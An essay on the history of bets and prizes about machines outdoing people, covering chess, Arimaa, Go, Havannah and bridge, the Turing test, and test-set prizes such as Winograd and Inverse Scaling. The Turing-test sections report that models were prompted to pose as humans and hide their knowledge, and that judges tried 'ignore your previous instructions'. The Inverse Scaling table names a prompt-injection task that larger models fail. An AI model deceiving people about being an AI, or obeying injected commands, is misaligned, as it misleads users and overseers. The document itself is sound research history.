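Carnegie Mellon's Fredkin Prize, founded in 1980, was a standing prize that its sponsor hoped to pay out. It had three awards, for a program of master strength, one of International Master strength, and one that beat the world champion. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Deep Thought's makers received the second award, $10,000, in 1989. *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize* (Berliner, 1989) reported that the program had already beaten an International Master, Igor Ivanov, at the 1988 US Open, although hardware and software faults spoiled its overall result there.

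At a computing conference in 1984, a panel could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the best human chess player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. In 1989 IBM began the project that became Deep Blue. The machine lost to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in Philadelphia in 1996 and beat him in a rematch in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second, using hundreds of chips designed only for chess. Its creators, Feng Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane, shared the $100,000 top award, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*.

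Chess programs won the Fredkin Prize award for International Master strength in 1989 and the award for beating the world champion eight years later. A single prize for beating the champion would not have shown in 1989 that machines had already made most of the progress needed to win it.

### Arimaa, a game designed to resist computers

Kasparov's defeat prompted Omar Syed, a computer engineer, to design a game that people could play with an ordinary chess set but that would be harder for computers than chess. Syed (2015) recalls publishing the rules of the game, Arimaa, in 2003 and offering a $10,000 prize for a program that could defeat the top human player before 2020.

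Under the full terms on the Arimaa website, a program first had to win a yearly tournament against other programs, then defeat three selected human players, with at least three games against each. It also had to run on an ordinary computer that anyone could buy, which ruled out special chips like Deep Blue's. The organisers were confident that the game would remain "the domain of humans for years to come".

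Each player has an elephant, a camel, two horses, two dogs, two cats and eight rabbits, in descending order of strength. On each turn, a player can take up to four steps, with one piece or several, and each step moves a piece to a neighbouring square. A stronger piece can push or pull a weaker enemy piece, and can freeze an adjacent one that has no friendly piece beside it. A piece on any of the board's four trap squares disappears unless a friendly piece is next to it. A player usually wins by getting a rabbit to the far side of the board.

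The four steps in a turn make the game hard for a computer to search. A player has about 30 choices for each step, so a turn allows about 810,000 sequences. Many of them lead to the same position, which leaves an average of about 17,000 distinct moves, compared with roughly 35 in chess. To look at every move and every reply, a program would have to examine about 290 million positions. Even Deep Blue would have needed more than a second to examine that many in chess.

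Wu explains in *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program* why the large number of possible moves hurt computers more than human players. The pieces move only one square per step, so the board changes slowly, and people can plan ahead and remember which patterns are good. Captures are also harder to force than in chess. A program therefore often reaches positions where nothing dramatic is about to happen and has to judge them by strategy.

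Human players won every challenge from 2004 to 2014, taking 82 of the 97 games. Their winning margins in 2013 and 2014, 8–1 and 7–2, were wider than the 6–3 scores of 2010 and 2012. In April 2015 the program Sharp won 7–2 against three strong players. David Wu, who wrote Sharp, had first entered the challenge in 2008 while he was a student at Harvard. He received $12,000, according to Harvard SEAS's *Alumni profile*.

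The official yearly matches gave outsiders no reason to expect the result, but Wu's own tests showed large gains. At fast time limits, Sharp gained at least 200 rating points before the 2014 competition and another 400 before the 2015 one. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. Sharp also scored 28–2 against human opponents in the games that decided which program would challenge the humans. Wu thought that some luck had probably helped.

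Sharp used the same basic method as chess programs, alpha-beta search. The program considers its moves, the replies to them and so on to a set depth, scores the positions it reaches, and assumes that each side will choose its best option. It drops a line of play once it can prove that the line cannot affect its choice. This saves the most work if the program looks at good moves first, which is hard in Arimaa because the good moves are mixed in with thousands of useless ones.

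Wu dealt with that problem by improving the search. In 2011 he trained a statistical model on thousands of games by expert players to predict which move an expert would choose. The expert's move was in the model's top 1% more than 80% of the time. But the model took about a tenth of a second to rank the moves in one position, so Sharp could use it only at the start of a search. For 2015 Wu wrote code that directly generated the moves most likely to matter, such as those that threaten a piece, defend a trap or escape capture. These were only about 3% of the legal moves, but by Sharp's own scoring they kept about 97% of the advantage that an expert's move had over passing. Sharp could then search the other moves less deeply, which immediately gained it 80 rating points. Wu had also let Sharp search complete moves as well as single steps, so that it could try a promising four-step move without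 exploring every other move that began the same way.

Wu improved Sharp's evaluation of quiet positions by more ordinary means. The program scored positions with thousands of lines of handwritten code and hundreds of numbers, which Wu adjusted by hand and tested in games between versions of Sharp.

Beating the best human players at a new game may also be easier than it sounds. David Fotland, whose program Bomb won the Arimaa computer championship every year through 2008, had pointed out in advance that a new game has no expert humans. Sharp's opponents had about twelve years of games to learn from, compared with centuries of recorded games for chess players. Wu thought there was a substantial chance that a human could reach the top again as players learned more. The prize ended with his win, so the organisers never held a rematch to test this.

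### Go: a million-dollar prize and a thousand-dollar bet

After Deep Blue, many people saw Go as the next game at which humans could still beat computers. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) called Deep Blue's way of playing "powerless" against Go's intricacies. Matthew Ginsberg, who wrote a bridge program called GIB, reports in *GIB* that the professional Janice Kim beat one of the strongest Go programs in 1997 despite giving it a 25-stone head start. He thought that Go depended on recognising patterns and not on search.

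By then, the Ing Foundation of Taiwan had been sponsoring an international computer Go contest since 1987, according to computer-go.info. The winning program could then play young human champions, starting with extra stones on the board as a handicap. Each success earned prize money and a chance to play with a smaller handicap.

Smart Games, Fotland's site, lists prizes from NT$100,000 (New Taiwan dollars) for a win with a sixteen-move handicap to NT$40 million, more than US$1 million, for beating a top professional on equal terms in a best-of-seven match. The program Goliath won the sixteen-move prize in 1991. Handtalk won the next two in 1995 and the ten-move prize in 1997, and no program won any of the remaining prizes. The foundation offered the top prize only through 2000.

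*Million-dollar prize on offer* (1998), on computer-go.info, correctly forecast that programs had little prospect of winning the top prize for at least ten years. In 2008 the program MoGo, running on a supercomputer with 800 nodes, still needed a nine-stone handicap to beat a professional. But in October 2015 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 without a handicap, as Ritter (2016) reported the following January in *Beyond chess*. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016 and Ke Jie, then ranked first, in May 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*. The foundation kept its million dollars because its offer had ended fifteen years before a program could win the prize.

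John Tromp's bet concerned a more modest level of play. In 1997 Darren Cook, a software developer, asked Go programmers when a program would reach 1-dan, the first expert amateur grade. Tromp, a computer scientist one grade below that, wondered whether people would be so optimistic with $1,000 at stake. He offered to bet that no program would beat him over ten games by the end of 2010, and Cook accepted.

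The original terms, set in 1997, allowed any program on any hardware that Cook could bring to the playing site. In 2010 Cook and Tromp had to agree on what hardware was reasonable. Cook thought a couple of powerful machines of the kind an enthusiast might own at home would be fair, and Tromp accepted a limit of $5,000. They later agreed that the first two games must use a computer in the room and that the others could use a remote one. They also cut the match from ten games to seven, and they lengthened the time limits because somebody had to carry each move between the board and the computer.

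The choice of program mattered more than any of this. The program Zen had reached 3-dan on an internet Go server in 2009 and, according to computer-go.info, should have been able to beat Tromp. But Zen's author had said that it would not take part, and Cook used Fotland's Many Faces of Go on his laptop. Tromp won 4–0 in London in December 2010. Both he and the programs had improved since 1997. His European grade was now 2-dan, so a program had to be stronger to beat him. The International Go Federation's *Flying Finn wins London Open* reports that he thought the games were closer than the score. He would not repeat the bet because he expected to lose within a couple of years.

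In January 2012 Tromp played Zen over the internet in a best-of-five match, which American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012) announced. Zen won 3–1. Most people who gave a view in 2010 had expected Tromp to win, but 24 of the 39 voters in a forum poll on the rematch picked Zen. Players also argued about the result in the poll's thread, *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet*, by gogameguru, hyperpape and Uberdude. One had thought several games would favour Tromp, since a person can learn a program's weaknesses. Another felt that Tromp had instead copied Zen's unusual moves in the centre of the board and played them worse than Zen did.

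Tromp's victory in 2010 therefore shows that he could beat the program Cook was able to get, but it is weak evidence of what computers in general could do then. Zen's server rank rose from 3-dan in 2010 to 5-dan in 2012, so the two matches cannot show whether Zen would already have won in London.

Zen and its rivals were strong because they used Monte Carlo tree search, which researchers introduced in 2006. A program using this method plays out thousands of partly random games from each promising move and favors the moves that lead to the most wins. Earlier Go programs had gained little from faster computers, but programs using the new method became stronger with more computing power.

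*Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012), by a programmer of about Tromp's strength, describes the disappointment this caused him. He had never believed people would stay ahead forever, but he had hoped that building a strong Go program would require understanding how human minds work. Readers pointed out that he had understated how much knowledge of Go Zen's author had built into the program. Zen's main method was still nothing like the way people play.

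### Havannah and the single game

In a 2002 open letter to *Abstract Games* magazine, Christian Freeling, the Dutch inventor of the board game Havannah, bet €1,000 that within ten years no program would beat him at it even once in ten games on a board with ten cells along each side. In Havannah, two players take turns placing stones on a hexagonal board, and a player wins by forming a closed ring, connecting two corners, or connecting three sides.

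No strong challenger appeared for several years. Then programmers who had seen Monte Carlo tree search improve Go programs applied it to Havannah. In October 2012 Freeling played ten games against three programs and won 7–3, according to the match page on MindSports. Lajkonik beat him twice and Castro once, according to Wikipedia's *Christian Freeling*, so he lost the €1,000. He wrote afterwards that "no abstract strategy game seems safe" from AI.

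Freeling was still clearly the better player, and he would have won his bet on Levy's terms. Levy lost one of five games to Chess 4.7 and still won his. A program that wins only one game in fifteen has an even chance of winning at least one of ten, so Freeling was in effect predicting that programs would still almost never beat him ten years later. That was a far bolder prediction than that he would win the match.

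### Zia Mahmood's million pounds

Zia Mahmood, one of the world's best bridge players, personally offered more money over a game than any other doubter. Bridge is a card game in which two pairs bid for the right to choose the trump suit and then play out the cards. No player can see all four hands, so a program cannot simply search the possible plays as it would in chess.

Accounts of the terms of Zia's bet differ. In May 1989, Wignail wrote in *Can computers play bridge?* that Zia had offered £1 million of his own money to anyone who could produce a computer that beat him. Tech Monitor reported that the program had to beat Zia and his partner. Gross (2017), in *Bridge*, describes a bet that computers could never beat a team of Zia's choosing. None of the three accounts mentions an end date.

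Gross also writes that Zia made the offer 25 years before her article and withdrew it four years later, which would put the withdrawal in about 1996. Wignail's report shows that Zia made the offer earlier than Gross says, so it probably stood for about seven years.

Derek Rimington, a bridge expert and computer programmer, advised Zia not to let one machine play both partners' hands, because it might look at cards that a human player could not see. He added that even two separate machines might pass information by radio or laser. Organisers of the computer championships took until 2001 to limit each computer to one player, and even then nothing prevented the networked machines from cheating, as *GIB* (2011) notes.

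Zia withdrew because the programs were improving faster than people had expected. The first good evidence about their strength came two years later, at the 1998 world championships, where 35 human players and Ginsberg's program GIB tried to solve twelve very difficult problems in playing the cards. *Last chance* (Robson, 1998) reports that GIB came twelfth, although the contest did not test bidding or defence. That year GIB also played a 14-deal match against Zia and Michael Rosenberg, another world champion, and lost by only 6.4 IMPs, the unit of bridge scoring. Over so few deals, luck in the cards could easily have produced that margin between equal players or hidden a real difference.

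Zia nevertheless withdrew the offer while he was still ahead. According to Gross, computers had not reached world-class level by 2017, about two decades later. The withdrawal is weak evidence of how well the programs played, but it made sense financially. He stood to lose £1 million if a machine beat him and would collect nothing if none did, and the offer had no deadline after which he could declare himself the winner.

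### Winning on the date, and the method that won

| Wager | What the machine had to do | Time allowed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy's chess bet, £1,250 | Beat Levy in a match | 1968–1978 | Levy won 3½–1½; Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in 1989 |
| Fredkin Prize for chess, top award $100,000 | Beat the world champion | From 1980 | Deep Blue's makers won it in 1997 |
| Ing Prize for Go, top award NT$40 million | Beat a top professional without a handicap | Until 2000 | Nobody won the top award; AlphaGo reached that level in 2016 |
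| Zia's bridge offer, £1 million | Beat Zia and his partner or team | No end date | Zia withdrew it in about 1996 |
| Tromp's Go bet, $1,000 | Beat Tromp in a match | 1997–2010 | Tromp won 4–0; Zen beat him 3–1 in 2012 |
| Freeling's Havannah offer, €1,000 | Win one game in ten | 2002–2012 | Freeling lost three games and the money |
| Arimaa Challenge, $10,000 | Beat three strong players on an ordinary computer | 2003–2020 | Sharp won 7–2 in 2015 |

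Levy and Tromp both won their bets but later lost to a machine, Levy after eleven years and Tromp after just over one. Both men saw the defeat coming. Tromp refused to renew his bet straight after winning it 4–0, and Levy stopped betting after a 4–0 win of his own.

The doubters were less accurate in predicting how a machine would win. Levy based his 1973 forecast on the lack of conceptual progress, but programs beat him by searching faster and deeper, without many new ideas. McCarthy bet against Levy but shared his assumption that a program would need something like understanding to play at that level. They disagreed only about whether a program would have it within ten years.

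The Arimaa organisers had hoped that their prize would inspire "radically different ways of replicating this astonishing human capability in software", but Wu won it with a refined version of chess search. His program had a little of what Dreyfus thought a computer could not have, since it picked out a few promising moves before it calculated. It chose them using handwritten rules and statistics from expert games, however, without any general awareness of the position. Freeling had also believed that Havannah called for human strategic thinking, and he lost to programs that played out random games.

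The doubters had a better case at the highest level of Go. ChessBase's *Forget chess* quotes Fotland's opinion that a strong Go program would teach people more about making computers think like humans than a strong chess program would. ChessBase expected brute force to produce a strong Go program first. Monte Carlo search did reach strong amateur level before any more human-like method, but programs that relied on it still needed a head start against professionals. AlphaGo needed none because it added neural networks, which learned from millions of positions to recognise promising moves and judge who was winning. This was much closer to the pattern recognition that Ginsberg had said Go required. He was right that programs lacked this ability in the 1990s, but a computer acquired it within twenty years.

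## The Turing test bet and the Loebner Prize

In a Turing test, judges exchange typed messages with a machine and a person and then say which is which. The machine passes if the judges do no better than chance. The result therefore depends on the judges, unlike in a game, where the rules settle who has won.

Alan Turing's own standard, in 1950, was slightly different. He began with a parlour game in which a man pretends to be a woman, a woman tries to show that she is the real one, and an interrogator in another room has to tell them apart. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, staged the original game at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand to measure how often interrogators go wrong. The interrogators were right in 16 of 37 games, which is close enough to chance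 that the two standards are much the same.

Turing left most of the other conditions open, and each can change the result. A judge with five minutes can ask only a handful of questions, and a program can use up some of that time with long answers. Judges who share a background with the human contestant can ask about things an outsider wouldn't know. A dull or evasive human contestant, often called a foil, makes the test easier for the machine, which only has to seem more human than the foil does.

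### The Loebner Prize

The American businessman Hugh Loebner paid for the first regular contest of this kind, which ran from 1991 to 2019. Each year the best program won a bronze medal and up to several thousand dollars, whether or not it had fooled anybody. According to Temtsin and colleagues, a program that fooled half the judges would earn a silver medal and $25,000, and the gold medal and $100,000 were for a version of the test that also required a robot body. The organisers varied the conversations from 5 to 25 minutes over the years, but no program won silver or gold.

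Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist, criticised the contest in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). In the first year the organisers limited each conversation to one topic. The winning program's topic was whimsical conversation, which excused replies that made no sense, and half of the ten judges took it for a person. Three judges mistook a woman answering questions on Shakespeare for a program. At least one of them thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

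Shieber argued that a prize helps research only if its goal lies slightly beyond what people can already do. His example of a good prize was the Kremer Prize for human-powered flight, which the industrialist Henry Kremer offered in 1959 and Paul MacCready's team won in 1977. Engineers already understood wings and had light materials, and the remaining task was to combine them cleverly. In 1991, a program that could pass for human was much further off. Contestants who cannot make real progress towards a goal still want to win the yearly medal, and the easiest way is to find tricks that work on judges.

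The contest's history fits his argument. In nearly three decades, no program won the silver medal, and the programs that eventually fooled half of their judges came from companies that were not trying to win the prize. The Fredkin Prize for chess had lower awards that programmers could reach within a few years. The Loebner Prize's lower award, the silver medal, was out of reach, and the bronze required only that a program be better than its rivals.

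Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at MIT, thought the contest was an embarrassing publicity stunt. In 1995 he offered $100 to the first person who got Loebner to revoke his prize. Loebner had promised to end the contest once a program won the top award, so he replied that Minsky would owe that program's author $100 and was therefore a co-sponsor. Neither the top award nor Minsky's $100 was ever paid. Loebner died in 2016. In 2019 the organisers dropped the comparison with human contestants and let the public vote for its favourite chatbot, and they have not held the contest since.

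### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program had passed the Turing test for the first time. The program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy in five-minute conversations and fooled 33% of the judges. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman"*, pointed out that the organisers had mistaken Turing's forecast for a pass mark. Turing had predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes, but he never wrote that a machine which managed this would have passed.

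*No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), a post on a Harvard blog, objects that if a third of the judges were wrong, about two thirds were right, which is clearly better than chance. It adds that the program talked about as badly as many other chatbots. The program's character also helped. Temtsin and colleagues note that judges may forgive a boy writing in a second language for odd grammar and for knowing little.

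Ray Kurzweil had reason to welcome the announcement, since he had bet in 2002 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. But he found the program lacking and published a transcript of his conversation with it. According to Press and Appearances, he expected a long run of dubious claims before a real success. The announcement could not have won him the bet, because the Long Now Foundation, which runs Long Bets, must arrange the deciding test under the bet's rules.

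### The rules Kapor and Kurzweil agreed

The $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Mitch Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The rules, which KurzweilAI published in April 2002, are far more demanding than those of any other contest.

A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil or his nominee has one seat, Kapor or his nominee has another, and those two choose the third member. The committee picks three judges and three human foils whom the judges do not know. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text for two hours apiece, or eight hours per judge and 24 hours in total. The computer and the foils may invent life stories. The foils must be human as the term was understood in 2001, without help from any computer or brain implant.

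The computer has to meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed those of at least two of the three foils.

The ranking condition is harder to meet. Suppose the judges cannot tell the computer from the foils, so each ranks the four candidates at random and names the lowest-ranked one as the machine. Each judge then has a one in four chance of naming the computer, and at least two of the three miss it about 84% of the time. But the computer meets the ranking condition only 9 times in 16, or about 56%. Whenever it does, it also meets the other condition, because a computer that two judges rank last has a median rank of 1, lower than any foil's. A perfect imitation would therefore fail a single trial about 44% of the time.

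A test session consists of at least three such trials, and the published rules do not include a method for combining their results. Under the same assumptions, a perfect imitation would pass all three trials about 18% of the time, at least two 59% of the time, and at least one 92% of the time, so the committee's choice of how many passes to require could decide the bet.

Kurzweil can also have more than one attempt. He or a committee member may call a session before 2029 if they find the money, but the foundation does not have to run more than two early sessions. Kapor wins only if the computer fails every session, including the last one in 2029.

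### What each man argued

In *Bet 1*, the first entry on the Long Bets register, Kapor (2002) grants that a machine might get a perfect score on a university entrance exam or win a television quiz, since both rely on stored facts. He thinks conversation is different because a judge can ask about anything in human experience. He argues that people have bodies, senses and feelings, and learn mostly by living. Much of what they learn this way is tacit, meaning they cannot fully put it into words, so a computer will not find it by scanning books. A clever judge who asks about such things will notice what the computer doesn't know. Kapor also points to the field's record of over-optimism, such as the 1980s boom and bust of expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists.

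Kurzweil's case rested on the exponential growth of computing. He expected ordinary chips to match a generous estimate of the brain's processing power, 20 million billion operations a second, before 2020. Software was the harder problem, and he expected researchers to solve it by scanning the brain in ever finer detail and copying its methods. The resulting machine would educate itself by reading.

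In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002), Kurzweil called the point about book learning Kapor's most compelling. He answered that machines would have real or virtual bodies and would learn from dealing with people. He added that a machine would have to surpass human intelligence to pass the test, because it would have to defend a made-up life story, which is harder than defending a true one.

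The systems that now do best at passing for human learned from enormous amounts of text, rather than being copied from brain scans as Kurzweil planned. This is much closer to the book learning that Kapor expected to fail, so their results in conversation are a fair test of his argument.

### Controlled tests of language models

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, March 2025) reported that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the actual human. A fuller account, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a longer test. In the original two studies, 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online workers took turns as the judge and as the human competing with the machine. A judge chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes and then chose which was human. The researchers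 analysed 1,023 games.

The researchers told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, and judges chose it as the human 73% of the time. With the same instructions, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B was chosen 56% of the time. Without the persona, the rates were 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa, even though the researchers had told both models that they were in a Turing test and had to seem human. To check whether the judges were paying attention, the researchers also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which judges chose 23% of the time.

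LLaMa with the persona fooled 65% of the online workers but only 45% of the students. The students may have done better because they were talking to fellow students and could ask about campus life. Even so, GPT-4.5 fooled the students 69% of the time.

The longer test gave 205 online workers fifteen minutes per game. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so the researchers used GPT-5, which judges chose as the human 59% of the time. That figure is hard to compare with GPT-4.5's earlier 73%. The LLaMa results are easier to compare because the same model faced the same kind of judges in both tests, and its rate fell from 65% to 56%. The extra time may have helped the judges a little, though a drop of that size could also be due to chance.

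Temtsin and colleagues got almost the opposite result when they put no limit on time. They used OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, and 36 of 37 interrogators spotted it, after about 14 minutes on average. They suggested that short time limits explained the earlier successes, but their own data give this little support, since the length of a game had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right. The model and its instructions are a more likely cause of the difference. GPT-4-Turbo was already old when the later studies appeared, and the researchers had asked it to answer in formal language, in at most two sentences, whereas the persona that worked for Jones and Bergen used slang.

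A Finnish experiment in May 2026 supports that reading. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which has far less training text than English and whose everyday speech differs a lot from the written language. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own instructions from the game description given to the human players. The 36 judges had no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Seventeen judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. A sample this small could easily miss a modest advantage for the judges, but the result rules out anything like the 36 out of 37 in New Zealand.

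Many of the Finnish judges went wrong because they trusted an answer's style. Half of them started with clues such as slang or a missing comma, and they were wrong more often than right when they relied on these. They did better when they tested for the known weaknesses of language models. Jones and Bergen's judges were also most accurate when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, though few tried either.

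The evidence on Kapor's argument is mixed. Questions about human experiences were among the least useful that Jones and Bergen's judges asked, probably because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. But Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model had the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Kapor had this kind of knowledge in mind, and a judge with two hours has time to test for it.

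| Test | Length | Machine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, 2014 | 5 minutes | Eugene Goostman | Fooled 33% of judges |
| Jones and Bergen | Up to 5 minutes, shared between two chats | GPT-4.5 with persona | Chosen as the human in 73% of games |
| Jones and Bergen | 15 minutes, shared between two chats | GPT-5 with persona | Chosen as the human in 59% of games |
| Temtsin and colleagues | No limit; 14 minutes on average | GPT-4-Turbo | Fooled 1 of 37 interrogators |
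| Segersven and Henttonen | No limit; 30 to 100 minutes | ChatGPT 5.2 | Fooled 16 of 36 judges, with 3 undecided |
| Kapor–Kurzweil bet | 2 hours with each candidate | Any computer | Must fool 2 of 3 judges and match 2 of 3 foils in the ranking |

A judge in the fifteen-minute test had about seven and a half minutes for each witness, so a judge in the bet will have sixteen times as long. The Finnish games come closer, but half of those judges asked five questions or fewer. A committee member on Kapor's side will also help choose the bet's judges, and he will probably want people who know how language models fail. None of the experiments used such judges. Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models, or used them more often, were no better at spotting them, but they did not recruit experts.

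### Losing on a technicality

Some forecasters think Kurzweil could be right about what machines can do and still lose the bet. A commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?* argued that nobody will ever train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test requires, so by the letter of the rules Kurzweil should lose. Companies train their assistants to be honest and helpful, and an assistant that admits to being an AI fails at once. An assistant may also give itself away by knowing too much. In Jones and Bergen's games, judges who picked a witness as the human because the witness didn't know something were among the most accurate. According to a summary by the blogger Wink, Kurzweil makes the same point in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, where he says AI now has to play dumb because no person could know so much or write so fast.

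The first half of the objection is weak. Nobody needs to train a model specially if a page of instructions is enough, and UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* quotes Cameron Jones calling such prompting "relatively easy". LLaMa's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are public, so a team could also train a copy to stay in character without its developer's help. Kurzweil chooses the computer for any session he calls. He would need a small team, some money and a few months, which is modest for a bet that has run for over twenty years.

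Knowing too much is a more serious problem, because a model has to hide its knowledge for hours while a hostile judge tries to draw it out. In the same discussion on Manifold, somebody had apparently suggested that Kapor would break the spirit of the bet if he won because the computer was too clever. The commenter disagreed. Kapor had written about how hard it would be to imitate a person exactly, and Turing knew that his test required more than intelligence. Kurzweil accepted this handicap in 2002, when he wrote that a machine would have to surpass people to pass, so it would be odd for him to call it unfair now.

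The two men can change the rules if they agree that one is unfair or does not fit Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. A change could help Kurzweil, but Kapor has no need to agree. If Kapor wins only because the computer knew too much, however, his reason for betting will have been wrong, since he expected judges to identify the computer by what it did not know.

### Where the bet stands

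The bet is open, and neither man appears to have conceded. Kurzweil has kept to his prediction of 2029 throughout. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, he said he did not think a fifteen-minute test was enough, so he is unlikely to count the results of 2025 and 2026 as a victory.

Forecasters mostly favour Kurzweil. On Metaculus, the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) stood at 85% in October 2025, with 525 forecasters. Traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave him a 60% chance in July 2025. Both figures predate the fifteen-minute test and the Finnish one, whose results should have raised them somewhat since. On a related Metaculus question, about when an AI will first pass a long test with well-informed, hostile judges, the median forecast was May 2029, less than eight months before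 Kapor would win.

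## Prizes for beating a test set

The bet between Kapor and Kurzweil needs three judges and 24 hours of conversation for each trial. A test set needs neither, because every question has a known answer and a short program can score the answers. The prize's designer looks for questions that people find easy and existing machines get wrong. The designer publishes some of them so that programmers can see what is wanted, keeps others secret, and pays whoever reaches a stated score on the secret ones.

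The designers of these test sets usually claim that machines cannot yet answer the questions, and they can check this before the prize opens. They also tend to claim that answering the questions requires a particular ability, such as common sense. A high score shows that a machine can answer them, but people can still disagree about which ability that required.

The secret questions guard against contamination, since a language model trained on much of the web will have read any test set posted there, often along with discussion of the answers. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how one set of puzzles deals with this. Anyone can download 1,000 training puzzles and 120 test puzzles. Another 120 are "semi-private", meaning a few outside parties may have seen them, and a final 120 have never left the organisers' control.

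The organisers need the semi-private puzzles because companies such as OpenAI do not hand over their strongest models. To test one, the organisers have to send their questions to the company's computers, and they can keep a question completely secret only by running the program on machines they control. A model can therefore beat the test without being eligible for the prize.

### Winograd schemas

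Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a pronoun test in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test. He named it the Winograd Schema Challenge after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the original example. Levesque's best-known question begins, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." The program has to identify what is too large, which is the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", the answer becomes the suitcase.

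The two versions have the same grammar. A reader gets both right by knowing that an object won't fit in a container if the object is too big or the container is too small. The tester uses one randomly chosen version of each pair, so a program with a fixed habit, such as always picking the nearest noun, will be right half the time.

Levesque also tried to exclude clues that made a question too easy. He would not have accepted a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills cannot be pregnant. He ruled out a racing car passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together in print. Ernest Davis, who later framed the proof task in the Marcus–Brundage bet, wrote most of the published questions in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day and writing about three pairs in that time.

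Nuance Communications, a speech-software company, offered $25,000 for a program that scored at least 90%. The only contest took place in July 2016 and opened with 60 simpler pronoun questions. The best program got 58% of them right, compared with about 45% for guessing, so no program advanced to the real schemas. According to Wikipedia's article on the challenge, the organisers cancelled a second contest in 2018 for lack of prospects, and Nuance no longer offers the prize.

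That same year a program reached 57.1% on the published schemas, which *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) counts as the first result better than chance. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student at Oxford, and his colleagues reached 72.5%. By November another group had reached 90.1%, using a language model also trained on about 40,000 similar questions written by paid online workers. The prize had disappeared about a year earlier, although the 90.1% was on questions that had been on the web for years, and Nuance would have used new ones.

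Levesque's colleagues Kocijan, Davis, Gary Marcus and others wrote in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that solving the schemas is no substitute for common-sense reasoning, let alone intelligence. They had wrongly assumed that anyone could easily tell whether a schema met Levesque's conditions. For example, nobody had specified which collection of texts should be used to decide whether two words often occur together. They had also assumed that a system able to solve the schemas would know a great deal more.

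Several people had warned the doubters about this in advance. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved the pronouns without any understanding. The language researcher Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student could probably solve it with the right resources, and Kocijan and colleagues note that a graduate student did. These warnings make the doubters' reading more credible and less like an excuse made up after losing. They show that this test could not settle the question, though not that the 2019 systems lacked all common sense.

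Charles Ortiz and others suggested in 2013 that programs should also explain their answers. That would have made the test harder to game, but people would have had to judge the explanations, and avoiding human judges was one reason for replacing the Turing test.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

In 2022 a group of researchers launched the Inverse Scaling Prize, which rewarded people for finding test questions rather than answering them. Language models usually improve as developers make them larger and train them on more text. The prize offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. A fault that grows with size would matter because companies could not expect a larger model to fix it. The organisers ran the entries on several families of models, including unreleased ones from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that entrants could not simply tune a task to the models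 they could use.

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that they received 99 entries and gave eleven of them third prizes of $5,000. Nobody won the $100,000 grand prize or a second prize of $20,000.

| Winning task | What the model had to do | What larger models tended to do |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, mistakes included | Correct the mistakes |
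| Memo Trap | End a famous saying with a different word | Give the famous ending |
| Redefine | Use a symbol in a new sense, such as π for 462 | Use the normal sense |
| Prompt Injection | Repeat a text that contains a command | Obey the command |
| Modus Tollens | Accept "if P then Q; not Q; so not P" | Reject the argument |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break off a simple pattern | Continue it |
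| NeQA | Answer a question that contains "not" | Ignore the "not" |
| Sig Figs | Round a number to a given number of significant figures | Round to decimal places |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the new fact that would help answer a question | Pick a fact already given |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a gamble by its odds | Judge it by how it turned out |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve a problem that follows similar solved ones | Copy an earlier answer |

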